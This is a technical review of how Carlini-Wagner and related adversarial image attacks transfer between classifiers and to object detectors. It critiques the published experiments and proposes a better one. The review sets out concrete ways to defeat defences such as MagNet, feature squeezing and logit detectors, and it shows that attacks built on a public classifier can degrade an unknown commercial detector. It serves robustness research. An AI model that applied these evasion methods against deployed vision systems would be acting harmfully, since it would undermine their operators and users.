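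If all the logits are multiplied by ten, the labels and the boundary don't change, but the lead becomes 60 and the gradient's norm becomes 100. The distance at κ = 20 falls to 0.8, and it takes κ = 200 to bring it back to 2.6. Defensive distillation makes logits about 100 times larger, which would reduce the distance at κ = 20 to 0.62. The same κ can therefore add a lot to the distance on one network and almost nothing on another.

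Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, ran into this problem when they attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers. With κ = 40, the attack almost never succeeded on the small network MobileNet-0.50-160, although other measurements showed it to be one of the easiest of the 18 to fool. Its logits probably cover too narrow a range for the target to lead by 40. Carlini's code counts an image as a success only if the target leads by at least κ. An image with a lead of 39 therefore counts as a failure even though it fools the network, so a low success rate at high κ is not evidence of robustness.

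### Transfer between MNIST classifiers

Carlini and Wagner expected an image that one network misclassifies by a wide margin to be more likely to fool another. To test this, they trained two networks of the same design, each on half of the MNIST training data. They attacked one with the confidence parameter κ set from 0 to 40 and tested the resulting images on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20 and then stayed near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, the rate didn't reach 100% until κ = 40.

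Carlini and Wagner plotted both targeted transfer, where the second network must output the attacker's chosen label, and untargeted transfer, where any wrong label counts. They did not report how much the larger margins changed the images. Their 2017 transfer attack on the extra-class defence had a mean L2 distance of 5.3, compared with 2.26 for the white-box version, which gives some idea of the increase.

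A second linear network helps explain why a larger margin works, and when it won't. Suppose it also has a lead of 6 and a gradient of norm 10, but its gradient is at an angle θ to the first network's. Moving the image a distance d along the first gradient reduces the second network's lead by only 10d cos θ, so the image has to move 0.6/cos θ to fool both.

| cos θ | Distance needed | κ needed |
|---|---|---|
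| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 54 |

If the gradients of the source and target networks are at right angles, no value of κ is large enough to make the attack transfer. Two networks with the same design and similar training data probably have fairly well-aligned gradients, so the original MNIST experiment was an easy case.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, got lower transfer rates even on MNIST. They repeated the transfer from an ordinary to a distilled network, using only targeted attacks. Few examples transferred with κ = 0. The C&W attack's transfer rate peaked at 87.4% for random targets, with κ = 40, and never exceeded 30.5% for the hardest target of each image. Raising κ further lowered the rate, and Chen and colleagues attributed this to the optimiser failing to reach the required margin. They used 1,000 steps for each value of c instead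 of 10,000, which may explain part of the difference from Carlini and Wagner's 100%.

Their own method, the elastic-net attack, did better. It keeps the C&W penalty but adds a multiple β of the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values:

$$\min_{x'} \; c \cdot f(x') + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

After each gradient step, the elastic-net attack resets every pixel value within β of the original and moves the others back toward the original by β. This removes small changes and leaves larger ones on fewer pixels. With β = 0, the formula is the same as for the C&W attack. The elastic-net attack transferred to the distilled network 98.6% of the time for random targets and 87% for the hardest targets. With κ = 0, the two attacks made changes of almost the same L2 size on the network they were made for, 2.00 for the elastic net and 1.97 for C&W. Evidently L2 distance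 and κ do not fully determine whether an image transfers.

### Feature squeezing

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, measured both success and distance as κ increased. Feature squeezing is a defence that runs the classifier twice, once on the image and once on a copy with fewer brightness levels or some smoothing. It rejects the image if the two outputs differ too much. Its inventors had tested it against C&W with κ = 10.

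This test resembles transfer to a second classifier, though it doesn't use one, because the wrong label has to survive a change in the network's input. Sharma and Chen attacked 100 images from each dataset. The table gives the C&W attack's success rates against the defence, with mean L2 distances in brackets. "Next class" targets the class that follows the correct one in the dataset's numbering, and "least likely" targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

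| Dataset | κ | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% (1.96) | 0% (2.75) | 0% (3.21) |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% (2.47) | 10% (3.42) | 24% (3.98) |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% (3.02) | 67% (3.97) | 91% (4.81) |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% (3.59) | 97% (4.94) | 100% (5.72) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% (0.27) | 0% (0.37) | 0% (0.45) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% (0.71) | 51% (0.90) | 6% (1.01) |
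| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% (1.42) | 98% (1.95) | 94% (2.13) |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (4.71) | 100% (4.96) |

The attack failed on every MNIST image at the κ setting the defence's inventors had used, but it nearly always succeeded at κ = 40. The defence had therefore looked strong only because the test used too small a margin.

On MNIST, the untargeted distance grows by 0.51 to 0.57 for every 10 added to κ, almost exactly as the linear model predicts. On CIFAR-10 the linear model doesn't hold, because each equal increase in the margin requires a larger change to the image than the last. Raising κ from 10 to 30 adds 0.44 to the distance, from 30 to 50 adds 0.70, and from 50 to 70 adds 1.41. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the untargeted change on CIFAR-10 grows from about one brightness level at κ = 10 to 13 at κ = 70.

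At high κ, the targeted attacks on MNIST succeed more often than the untargeted one, but only because they change the image more. At similar distances, the untargeted attack succeeds more often, with a rate of 87% at a distance of 3.59 compared with 10% for the next-class attack at 3.42.

Sharma and Chen's figures show the elastic-net attack outperforming C&W only on MNIST, although they say it does so in all cases. On MNIST, the untargeted elastic-net attack succeeded 80% of the time at an L2 distance of 2.77, compared with 64% at 3.02 for C&W. On CIFAR-10 with κ = 50, C&W's success rate was two to four percentage points higher for every kind of target.

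### Transfer on ImageNet

A larger κ helps transfer much less on ImageNet. Su and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of 18 networks and tested them on the other 17, which gave 306 pairs. Of the four attacks, the fast gradient sign method transferred best, followed by its multi-step version, the elastic-net attack, and untargeted C&W. Raising κ improved C&W's transfer only slightly.

This order is nearly the reverse of the attacks' strength on the network under attack, where the fast gradient sign method reached a random target less than 3% of the time. But the attacks changed the images by different amounts. The many-step attack in the main transfer test could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of the full range, or about 77 brightness levels, far more than C&W needs on ImageNet. Su and colleagues also calculated the transfer rate over all the examples, including those that had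 failed on the original network. Raising κ creates more of these failures, so the rate understates any gain in transfer.

Targeted transfer was much rarer than untargeted transfer for all the attacks, even though Su and colleagues counted a targeted example as successful whenever the chosen label was among the second network's top five predictions.

Lindqvist's *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) gives exact rates for untargeted attacks, using three ImageNet networks. Unlike Su and colleagues, Lindqvist counted only examples that had fooled the original network. The changes are averages of the largest change to any pixel value, converted here to brightness levels.

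| Attacked network | κ | Largest change | Also fools Inception v3 | Also fools VGG19 | Also fools ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0 | 2.6 levels | – | 17% | 12% |
| Inception v3 | 100 | 34 levels | – | 22% | 17% |
| VGG19 | 0 | 2.2 levels | 6% | – | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1.7 levels | 9% | 17% | – |

Raising the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 100 on Inception v3 made the largest change 13 times as big but added only five percentage points to the transfer rate. No attack with κ = 100 succeeded on VGG19 or ResNet-50.

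Even these low rates overstate the transfer, because Lindqvist did not exclude images that the second network gets wrong without an attack. Su and colleagues list ImageNet accuracies of 78.0% for Inception v3 and 71.1% for VGG19, so VGG19 must misclassify at least 9% of the images that Inception v3 gets right. That accounts for about half of the 17%.

Lindqvist's setup also shows signs of error. None of the targeted C&W L2 attacks fooled even the network they were made for, whereas Carlini and Wagner's reached every target on Inception v3. The C&W L∞ attack, which Lindqvist ran with another library, used the wrong pixel range and turned most of the VGG19 and ResNet-50 images blank. These images "transferred" 100% of the time because no classifier can find the original object in a blank picture, so the rate is not meaningful evidence of transfer. The small effect of κ is more credible because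 it agrees with the much larger test by Su and colleagues.

The linear table above probably explains the difference from MNIST. Su and colleagues found that the many-step gradient sign attack transferred almost perfectly between networks of the same family, such as ResNets of different depths, but often much less well to other families. If the gradients of two families are poorly aligned, a larger κ mostly moves the image further in a direction that has little effect on the second network.

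### Detecting low and high margins

Lindqvist suggests using poor transfer to detect attacks. The defender runs two networks of different design, such as VGG19 and Inception v3, and treats an image as suspicious if they give it different labels. An adversarial example made with κ = 0 that fools one network will usually fail on the other, so the labels will differ.

Lindqvist gives no detection rate for this idea, and its false alarms would be a problem on ImageNet. The two networks' accuracies differ by 7 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 7% of ordinary images, and probably more because they do not make all the same mistakes. An attacker who knows about both networks can also add their penalties together and aim for the same wrong label on both, as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout.

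A very high margin leaves different evidence, a large top logit. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) made three adversarial versions of a photograph of an arctic fox, using a stronger attack each time. ResNet-50 labelled all three "radio" with a probability of 1, but their top logits differed greatly. They also attacked 1,000 images with C&W at κ = 40. The probability reached 1 after a few steps, while the top logit kept rising.

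Their detector checks the logit directly. For each class, the defender collects the top logits of correctly classified training images and finds the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, which mark off the middle half of the values. The detector flags an image if

$$\max_i Z(x)_i \;>\; Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where k sets how strict the test is. If the middle half of the "radio" logits runs from 10 to 14 and k is 3, the limit is 26. On ResNet-50, a k of 1.5 wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary images, a k of 3 flagged 0.009%, and a k of 4 flagged none. On CIFAR-10, avoiding all false alarms took a k of 4.9.

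The test takes almost no computation, but an attacker can avoid it easily. With κ = 0, the target's logit barely exceeds the next highest, so the logits stay within the normal range. An attacker can even get a wide margin by lowering the highest competing logit instead of raising the target's. An attacker who knows the limit τ can also add a second penalty, max(Z(x′)_t − τ, 0), for exceeding it. Ozbulak and colleagues consider it unfair to assume that the attacker knows the defence, but an attacker with κ = 0 passes the test without that knowledge.

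The detector is also poorly suited to catching transfer attacks, which are the main reason to use a high κ. The attacker sets the margin on a substitute network, while the defender sees only their own network's logits. An image with a margin of 40 on the substitute may have a margin of 2 on the defender's network, which would not look abnormal.

### Choosing what to attack

The defence MagNet shows that the choice of substitute can matter more than κ. MagNet uses auto-encoders, networks that learn to reproduce typical images. It rejects an image if an auto-encoder reproduces it badly. It passes the remaining images through another auto-encoder to remove small adversarial changes, then classifies the result. *MagNet* (2017) reports that on MNIST the defence rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of C&W examples made for the classifier without the defence, at every tested value of κ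 from 0 to 40.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) confirms that the original C&W attack fails if the attacker doesn't know about the defence, although examples that also minimise L1 distance can get through. The C&W attack does work if the attacker knows what kind of defence to expect. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, assumed an attacker who has the classifier but not the defender's auto-encoders. They trained 32 auto-encoders of their own and minimised

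$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\; -\kappa\Big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

Here Rⱼ(x′) is the image after auto-encoder j has cleaned it, Dⱼ(x′) is a detector's reconstruction error, and τⱼ is the limit above which that detector rejects the image. The weights c and d balance the three parts. The attackers set κ to only 1 and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%, to give the adversarial examples some room for error.

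These targeted examples fooled the defender's version of MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Their mean L2 distance was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on the unprotected networks. An earlier attack with a margin of 40 failed against the same defence because it ignored the auto-encoders. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims security against this kind of attacker test the defence with examples made on a copy of it, not on an undefended classifier.

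When the attacker knows less about the target, an ensemble of varied networks can replace the exact copy. Liu, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, attacked six ImageNet classifiers together, two of them adversarially trained, and came fifth in a competition for targeted attacks on unknown models. They averaged the networks' cross-entropy losses instead of their probabilities. If one network gives the target a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, averaging the probabilities gives 0.45 and a loss of only 0.8, although the second network is far from fooled. Averaging the losses gives 3.5, and the attack can still lower this a lot by fooling the second network.

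Attacking an ensemble improves the direction of the change, whereas raising κ mainly increases its length. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all networks and a unique part, and the unique parts are at right angles to each other. If the shared part makes cos θ equal to 0.1 for any two networks, an attack on one network in the linear example has to move 6.0 to fool another, whatever the value of κ. Averaging the gradients of six networks shrinks the unique parts but not the shared one, which raises cos θ with a seventh network to 0.2 and halves the distance to 3.0.

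Other transfer attacks are also designed to find a better direction. Momentum averages the gradients of successive steps, which gives more weight to directions that recur. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, which makes the change less dependent on exact pixel positions. Su and colleagues found that their iterative gradient sign attack transferred better with fewer steps, presumably because later steps fit the change more closely to the network under attack.

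Most of this work uses an L∞ budget, as Lindqvist notes. A fixed budget makes transfer rates easier to compare because every attack has the same size limit, whereas raising κ increases both transfer and distance. Some of the attacks Lindqvist lists maximise the change in a hidden layer instead of the final logits. This could also suit object detectors, since their backbones often come from classifiers.

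## Whether images made to fool a classifier also fool a detector

There is little direct evidence on whether C&W L2 images made for a classifier also fool a detector. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (Gurbaxani and Mishra, 2018) tested such images on three detectors and reported no effect, but it shows only individual example images and gives no detection scores. Other classifier attacks, which change the image much more, often make detectors miss or mislabel objects. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, calls this cross-task transferability.

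### Single pictures with no visible effect

Gurbaxani and Mishra made adversarial examples for three ImageNet classifiers: VGG16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They used the fast gradient sign method and the C&W L2 attack with a chosen target label, and DeepFool without one. They then gave the images to three models pretrained on COCO. Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector RetinaNet had ResNet-50 backbones. Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to mark the exact pixels of each object, had a ResNet-101 backbone. In the published pictures, the attack made no visible difference to the models' output.

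Gurbaxani and Mishra name IoU as their main measure for detectors but report no IoU, mAP or success rate. They also don't say how many images they tested or which of the three attacks produced the pictures they show. If an attack fooled a detector on a quarter of images, there would still be a three in four chance that a single picture showed no effect.

They also give no κ for the C&W attack. Most of their other tests use a picture of a Labrador that ResNet-50 labels "tennis ball" with a probability of 75.65%, which allows a rough estimate of the target's lead over the next class. If the remaining 24.35% all belonged to one class, the lead would be ln(0.7565/0.2435), or about 1.1 logits. If the other 999 classes shared it equally, the lead would be about 8. Carlini and Wagner needed a κ of 20 to 40 for reliable transfer even between MNIST classifiers. Logit scales differ between networks,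 but this picture was probably unlikely to transfer well.

The strength of the fast gradient sign attack is also unclear, because Gurbaxani and Mishra set ε to 0.3 without giving the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 77 brightness levels and easy to see, but if they run from 0 to 255, it is less than a third of one level.

They may also have judged "no effect" loosely. In a similar test on a captioning model, they describe the captions before and after the attack as identical, but in one printed pair the caption changes from a baseball player throwing a ball to one swinging a bat.

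### Whether cropping explains the result

Gurbaxani and Mishra argue that a detector draws boxes around objects and passes each box to a classifier, which amounts to cropping the image. To show that cropping defeats the attack, they removed one row from the 224 by 224 Labrador picture, and the probability of "tennis ball" fell from 75.65% to 50.25%. After slightly more cropping, the label changed to "golden retriever". Magnifying the picture or rotating it by one degree also removed the target label. The target label remained after a 50% increase in brightness but not after a 100% increase.

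Unlike the earlier R-CNN, which classified separate crops, Faster R-CNN processes the whole image once in its backbone. Its second stage then pools the part of the feature grid under each proposal. The adversarial change therefore reaches the backbone intact. RetinaNet has no second stage, and Gurbaxani and Mishra saw no effect there either, so cropping cannot be the general explanation.

A weaker version of the argument is plausible. ResNet-50 averages its features over the whole image before it chooses a label, so changes anywhere in the image can contribute to the wrong one. A detector relies more on the features in and around each box. In the linear example, the original class leads by 6, and an attack with κ = 0 removes exactly that lead. Suppose the attack's effect is spread evenly over the image, and a box covers a quarter of it. If the original class also leads by 6 inside the box,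 only a quarter of the effect counts there, and the class still leads by 4.5. A κ of 18 would make up the difference, because a quarter of 24 is 6. (Real features also respond to pixels well outside the box, so the loss should be smaller.)

The cropping test shows less than Gurbaxani and Mishra claim. They write that the cropped picture returned to its original class, but ResNet-50 had labelled the original "Labrador retriever", not "golden retriever". Cropping removed the attacker's chosen label without restoring the correct one, so the picture still fooled the classifier by the standard of an untargeted attack.

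### Resolution, weights and labels

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) distinguishes between transfer across resolutions, across training datasets, across backbones and across detection algorithms. Going from an ImageNet classifier to a COCO detector can change the resolution, training data and backbone at once, along with the task and the set of labels.

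Resizing may weaken the attack. Enlarging a 224-pixel image to 600 pixels, the shorter side in the earlier Faster R-CNN example, stretches every pattern by a factor of 2.7, and interpolation blurs fine detail. The network's first filters still cover the same number of pixels, so they receive a larger, smoother version of the pattern the attacker designed. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) attributes differences in transfer across resolutions to how well each attack's changes survive resizing and interpolation. Its images came from attacks on detectors, but the same should apply to images made for classifiers.

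Training on boxes also changes the backbone's weights, but an attack may still work on a model with different weights. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) reports that image changes made for one Faster R-CNN model reduced the mAP of another, with the same architecture but different training data, from 58.70% to 13.14%. However, both models were detectors, so the attack did not have to transfer between tasks.

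More recent evidence suggests that shared training matters particularly for C&W-type attacks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 source-target pairs among 60 deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or generated rather than locate objects. Shared pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT, a variant of C&W, while an identical backbone mattered most for the other attack tested. An ImageNet classifier and a COCO detector often share pretraining but not later training.

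COCO's labels can be too broad to show that an attack has transferred to a detector. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 dog breeds, but COCO has only 80 classes and a single one for dogs. An attack that changes "Labrador retriever" to "golden retriever" fools the classifier, but the same change would not count as an error in a COCO detector, which should report "dog" for both breeds. Untargeted attacks are especially likely to cause this kind of switch between similar classes. "Tennis ball" is a better target because COCO has a class for sports balls.

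A detector may still find a dog in an image altered to make a classifier report another class. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 score each class separately, without a softmax that forces classes to compete. The C&W penalty only requires the target class's logit to exceed the others, which the attack can achieve by raising that logit and leaving the evidence for "dog" largely intact. To make a detector miss the dog, an attack has to push the dog's own score below the detection threshold.

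### A perceptual version of the attack

The Demiguise attack gives very different results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, kept the C&W penalty but replaced L2 distance with a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the features they produce in a pretrained VGG network. For each position in five of the network's layers, it takes the difference between the two sets of normalised features, weights the channels and squares the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. With D as this distance and λ as its weight, the attack minimises

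$$\lambda \cdot D(x, x') + \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

The cut-off at 0 corresponds to κ = 0. The attack can change pixel values a lot as long as the features stay similar, and Wang and colleagues report that many of the changes look like natural shifts in lighting or contrast. They describe the changes as much larger than those of plain C&W and say this is why the attack transfers to detectors.

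One experiment used Demiguise-C&W to attack four classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images from ten classes, all of which the classifiers labelled correctly before the attack. The altered images were then given to YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. An attack counted as successful if the detector gave no label or a wrong one. An image could have both errors, so the two error counts can add up to more than the number of successes.

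| Attacked classifier | Detector | Label missing | Label wrong | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | YOLOv3 | 197 | 86 | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN | 337 | 215 | 47.8% |
| VGG-19 | YOLOv3 | 413 | 557 | 78.8% |
| VGG-19 | Faster R-CNN | 579 | 395 | 78.2% |
| Inception v3 | YOLOv3 | 404 | 557 | 78.2% |
| Inception v3 | Faster R-CNN | 568 | 400 | 78.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | YOLOv3 | 401 | 561 | 78.0% |
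| MobileNet-v2 | Faster R-CNN | 570 | 409 | 78.3% |

The table has no results for the plain C&W L2 attack, so readers cannot tell from it how much the perceptual distance helped. It also gives no error rate for the original images. If a detection counted as wrong whenever it differed from the ImageNet label, some errors would occur even without an attack, because COCO lacks many ImageNet classes.

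YOLOv3 failed on only 25.0% of the images made for ResNet-50, so its failure rate on the original images is unlikely to be much higher. By this rough estimate, the changes to the images account for at least 53 of the 78 percentage points in its failure rate for the other three classifiers. But although VGG-19, Inception v3 and MobileNet-v2 are very different networks, their failure counts for each detector differ by at most 14 images out of 1,000. This suggests that the detectors may be responding more to a general change in the images, such as altered contrast, than to a weakness of the attacked classifier. A comparison with ordinary contrast changes of the same size would have tested this.

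Wang and colleagues also tried the perceptual distance with a momentum version of the fast gradient sign method. This attack succeeded on 82.4% to 89.8% of the images, but they set ε to 0.4, which on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a change of 102 brightness levels.

### C&W images after JPEG compression

Wang and colleagues tested plain C&W L2 on classifiers that compress each image before labelling it. At a JPEG quality of 75, 76.0% to 84.4% of the C&W images still fooled the classifier they were made for. The perceptual version's success rate was at most about three percentage points higher. After a filter reduced each colour channel to 16 brightness levels, 81.5% to 88.8% of the plain C&W images still fooled the classifier.

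These figures seem to conflict with the claim that small transformations remove the adversarial effect of such images, perhaps partly because the two groups define success differently. Gurbaxani and Mishra looked for the chosen label "tennis ball", whereas Wang and colleagues seem to have counted any wrong label. The cropped Labrador, labelled "golden retriever", would count as a failure by the first standard and a success by the second.

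Wang and colleagues' C&W images also probably had larger changes than necessary. They used a learning rate of 0.2, 20 times the rate in Carlini's code, so Adam's first step can move a mid-grey pixel by about 25 brightness levels. Their L2 attack also failed on two of the seven targets they tried for a picture of a school bus, although Carlini and Wagner had reached every target on ImageNet. The filter keeps 16 brightness levels, spaced 17 ordinary levels apart, so it should erase most changes of half a level, which is the average change Carlini and Wagner needed for a random ImageNet target. The compression results therefore show that some C&W images survive compression, but not that images with the smallest possible changes would.

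### Fixed-budget attacks against nine detectors

*Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) is the best source for mAP before and after an attack. Chen, He and colleagues compared their own attack, which uses a detector's gradients, with several attacks on the Inception v3 classifier, not including C&W. They attacked all 5,000 COCO validation images, used the classifier's output on each original image as its label, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 brightness levels.

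The experiment covered nine detectors and included a control, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9 levels. The table gives the mAP for four of the detectors and the mean across all nine.

| Change to the image | SSD512 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | EfficientDet | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 33.4 | 40.7 | 53.9 | 41.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 48.6 | 34.8 |
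| PGD | 26.4 | 30.4 | 35.4 | 51.1 | 37.7 |
| PGD averaged over darkened copies | 27.5 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 39.2 |
| PGD with momentum and input diversity | 22.9 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 32.8 |
| PGD with momentum and shifted copies | 20.1 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 47.1 | 29.6 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 16.4 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 42.3 | 25.9 |
| Generator trained on comics | 16.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 43.7 | 27.6 |

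The generators are networks trained to produce changes that fool Inception v3. (The mean for comics includes a score of 42.3 on one detector, where the paintings version scored 29.5. This is probably a copying error, and correcting it would lower the mean to about 26.)

Plain PGD lowered mAP by almost 4 points, but random noise did more damage on eight of the nine detectors. The comparison isn't exact because Chen, He and colleagues don't give the L2 size of the PGD changes, but it provides no evidence that PGD exploited anything the classifier and detectors had in common. The versions designed for transfer did better, and the best generator reduced the mean mAP by more than a third.

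C&W L2 usually makes far smaller changes than these attacks or the noise. For a random target, it changes the image by about half a brightness level per pixel value, compared with 9 levels for the noise and a limit of 16 for these attacks. If C&W changes harm a detector no more than noise of the same size, they would barely affect its mAP. The plain PGD result makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because C&W changes images in a different direction.

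### Flattening a hidden layer

*Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs a pretrained classifier but no label. The attack repeatedly changes the image to reduce the contrast of one hidden layer's output, measured as the standard deviation of its features, while keeping each pixel value within 16 levels of the original.

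Suppose a later layer computes a score as a weighted sum of features aᵢ with weights wᵢ. If the attack moves every feature a fraction s of the way to their mean, the score changes by

$$\Delta y = -s \sum_i (w_i - \bar{w})(a_i - \bar{a})$$

Moving a network's features toward their mean lowers the score, a weighted sum of the features, whenever large features coincide with large weights, which is usually how a network recognizes an object. For example, features of 6, 0 and 0 with weights of 1, 0 and 0 give a score of 6. Moving each feature halfway to the mean of 2 gives 4, 1 and 1, which lowers the score to 4. A detector also needs such scores, so flattening the features tends to make it miss objects, even if it doesn't share the classifier's labels.

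Lu and colleagues compared dispersion reduction with PGD and three transfer attacks on five detectors. C&W was again not included. Their tables for COCO and PASCAL VOC have no row for unaltered images. For 5,000 ImageNet images, they instead treated the detector's output on the original as correct, so every detector starts at an mAP of 100. The table shows what remained after plain PGD and dispersion reduction:

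| Attacked classifier and attack | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PGD, 20 small steps | 31.6 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| VGG16, PGD, 100 large steps | 18.7 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| VGG16, dispersion reduction | 17.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Inception v3, PGD, 20 small steps | 51.3 | 36.6 | 33.9 | 25.9 | 25.1 |
| Inception v3, PGD, 100 large steps | 33.3 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
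| Inception v3, dispersion reduction | 21.1 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-152, PGD, 20 small steps | 40.8 | 27.6 | 27.0 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-152, PGD, 100 large steps | 27.2 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-152, dispersion reduction | 21.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

These drops are far larger than the ones Chen, He and colleagues measured for plain PGD, even with the same limit of 16 levels. The scoring explains part of the gap, because any change in the detector's output counts as an error here, even if the original output was wrong. Lu and colleagues did not include a noise control. Chen, He and colleagues attacked only Inception v3, the weakest of the three sources in this table.

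The larger PGD steps change more pixel values by the full 16 levels allowed, which probably explains much of their advantage. C&W has no such limit on how much each pixel can change. Lu and colleagues also varied the number of steps and saw no sign that more steps hurt transfer to detectors, whereas Su and colleagues found that fewer steps helped transfer between classifiers.

Dispersion reduction was the strongest attack in 25 of 30 detection tests on COCO and VOC, but the published averages overstate its lead. Lu and colleagues report that it lowered average mAP to 12.8, compared with 16.7 for the best alternative, which combines momentum, input diversity and shifted copies. The alternative's average includes runs with 20 small steps as well as runs with 100 large ones, while dispersion reduction always had 100 large steps. When both attacks use 100 large steps, the alternative averages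 14.7, and the lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.9.

The group's earlier paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), recommended attacking middle layers, but the best layer differed between VGG16 and ResNet-152. For VGG16, attacking a middle layer left RetinaNet with an mAP of 18.3, compared with 31.8 for a shallow layer and 34.0 for a deep one. For ResNet-152, the deep layer worked best against both detectors, leaving RetinaNet with an mAP of 20.5, compared with 29.5 for the middle layer.

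Jia and colleagues also tested Google's commercial object detector on 100 images, again treating its original output as correct. Dispersion reduction lowered the mAP from 100 to about 33, and the two momentum-based attacks lowered it to between 36.5 and 46.7. They had no access to Google's model and sent it no trial images, so an attack on a public classifier can disrupt an unknown detector if the permitted change is large enough.

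### Shared backbones and newer detectors

The evidence is mixed on whether an attack on a classifier transfers best to a detector whose backbone began as that classifier. Demiguise-C&W images made for ResNet-50 fooled Faster R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, less often than images made for the other three classifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone does not necessarily help. But the ResNet-50 images fooled Faster R-CNN almost twice as often as they fooled YOLOv3, which has a different backbone, while images made for the other classifiers fooled both detectors about equally often. The shared backbone may therefore have helped the ResNet-50 images, which were weak for some other reason.

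In Lu and colleagues' test, PGD images made using VGG16 did more damage to the three detectors with ResNet-50 backbones than those made using ResNet-152. However, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks transferred between detection and segmentation models with similar backbones, even when their depths differed. Those attacks were made using models already trained to locate objects, so the backbones may have had more in common than a classifier's and a detector's do.

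Classifiers and detectors can also fail on the same images without any pixel-level attack. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered familiar objects in strange poses and found that 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception v3 also fooled YOLOv3. Inception v3 misclassified about 97% of random poses, so many of these images were probably just hard to recognize. The C&W attack, by contrast, leaves the object easy for a person to recognize.

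Recent work covers more types of models but often uses images made to fool something other than an ordinary classifier. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) tests images made for DETR. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) reports a large gap between images made for convolutional detectors and those made for transformer detectors, which suggests that success against Faster R-CNN may not carry over to DETR.

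Open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects that a user describes in words, often build on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP can also classify images, so attacks on it could plausibly transfer from classification to detection. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studies transfer between tasks for CLIP and models derived from it. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses CLIP models to make a single change that can be added to many images, and reports that it transfers across models and tasks, but such a universal change is very different from the smallest change to one image, which the C&W attack seeks. For detectors in general, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) links transfer to information about object boundaries, which the C&W penalty does not target.

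### The missing experiment

A direct test would run plain C&W L2 on several classifiers and measure the mAP of several detectors on the original and altered images. COCO's 5,000 validation images would suit this test because they have ground-truth boxes. The classifier's own label for each original image could serve as the label to attack, as in Chen, He and colleagues' test. Each target label should correspond to a different COCO class, so that changing one dog breed to another does not count as a success.

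The test should use several values of κ, such as 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Because κ values aren't comparable across networks, the results should also include the L2 distance and the success rate on the attacked classifier. Images that fail to reach a high κ should be handled separately, because leaving them out would make the remaining sample easier to fool. The experimenter should round the pixels in all images to whole brightness levels before running a detector on them.

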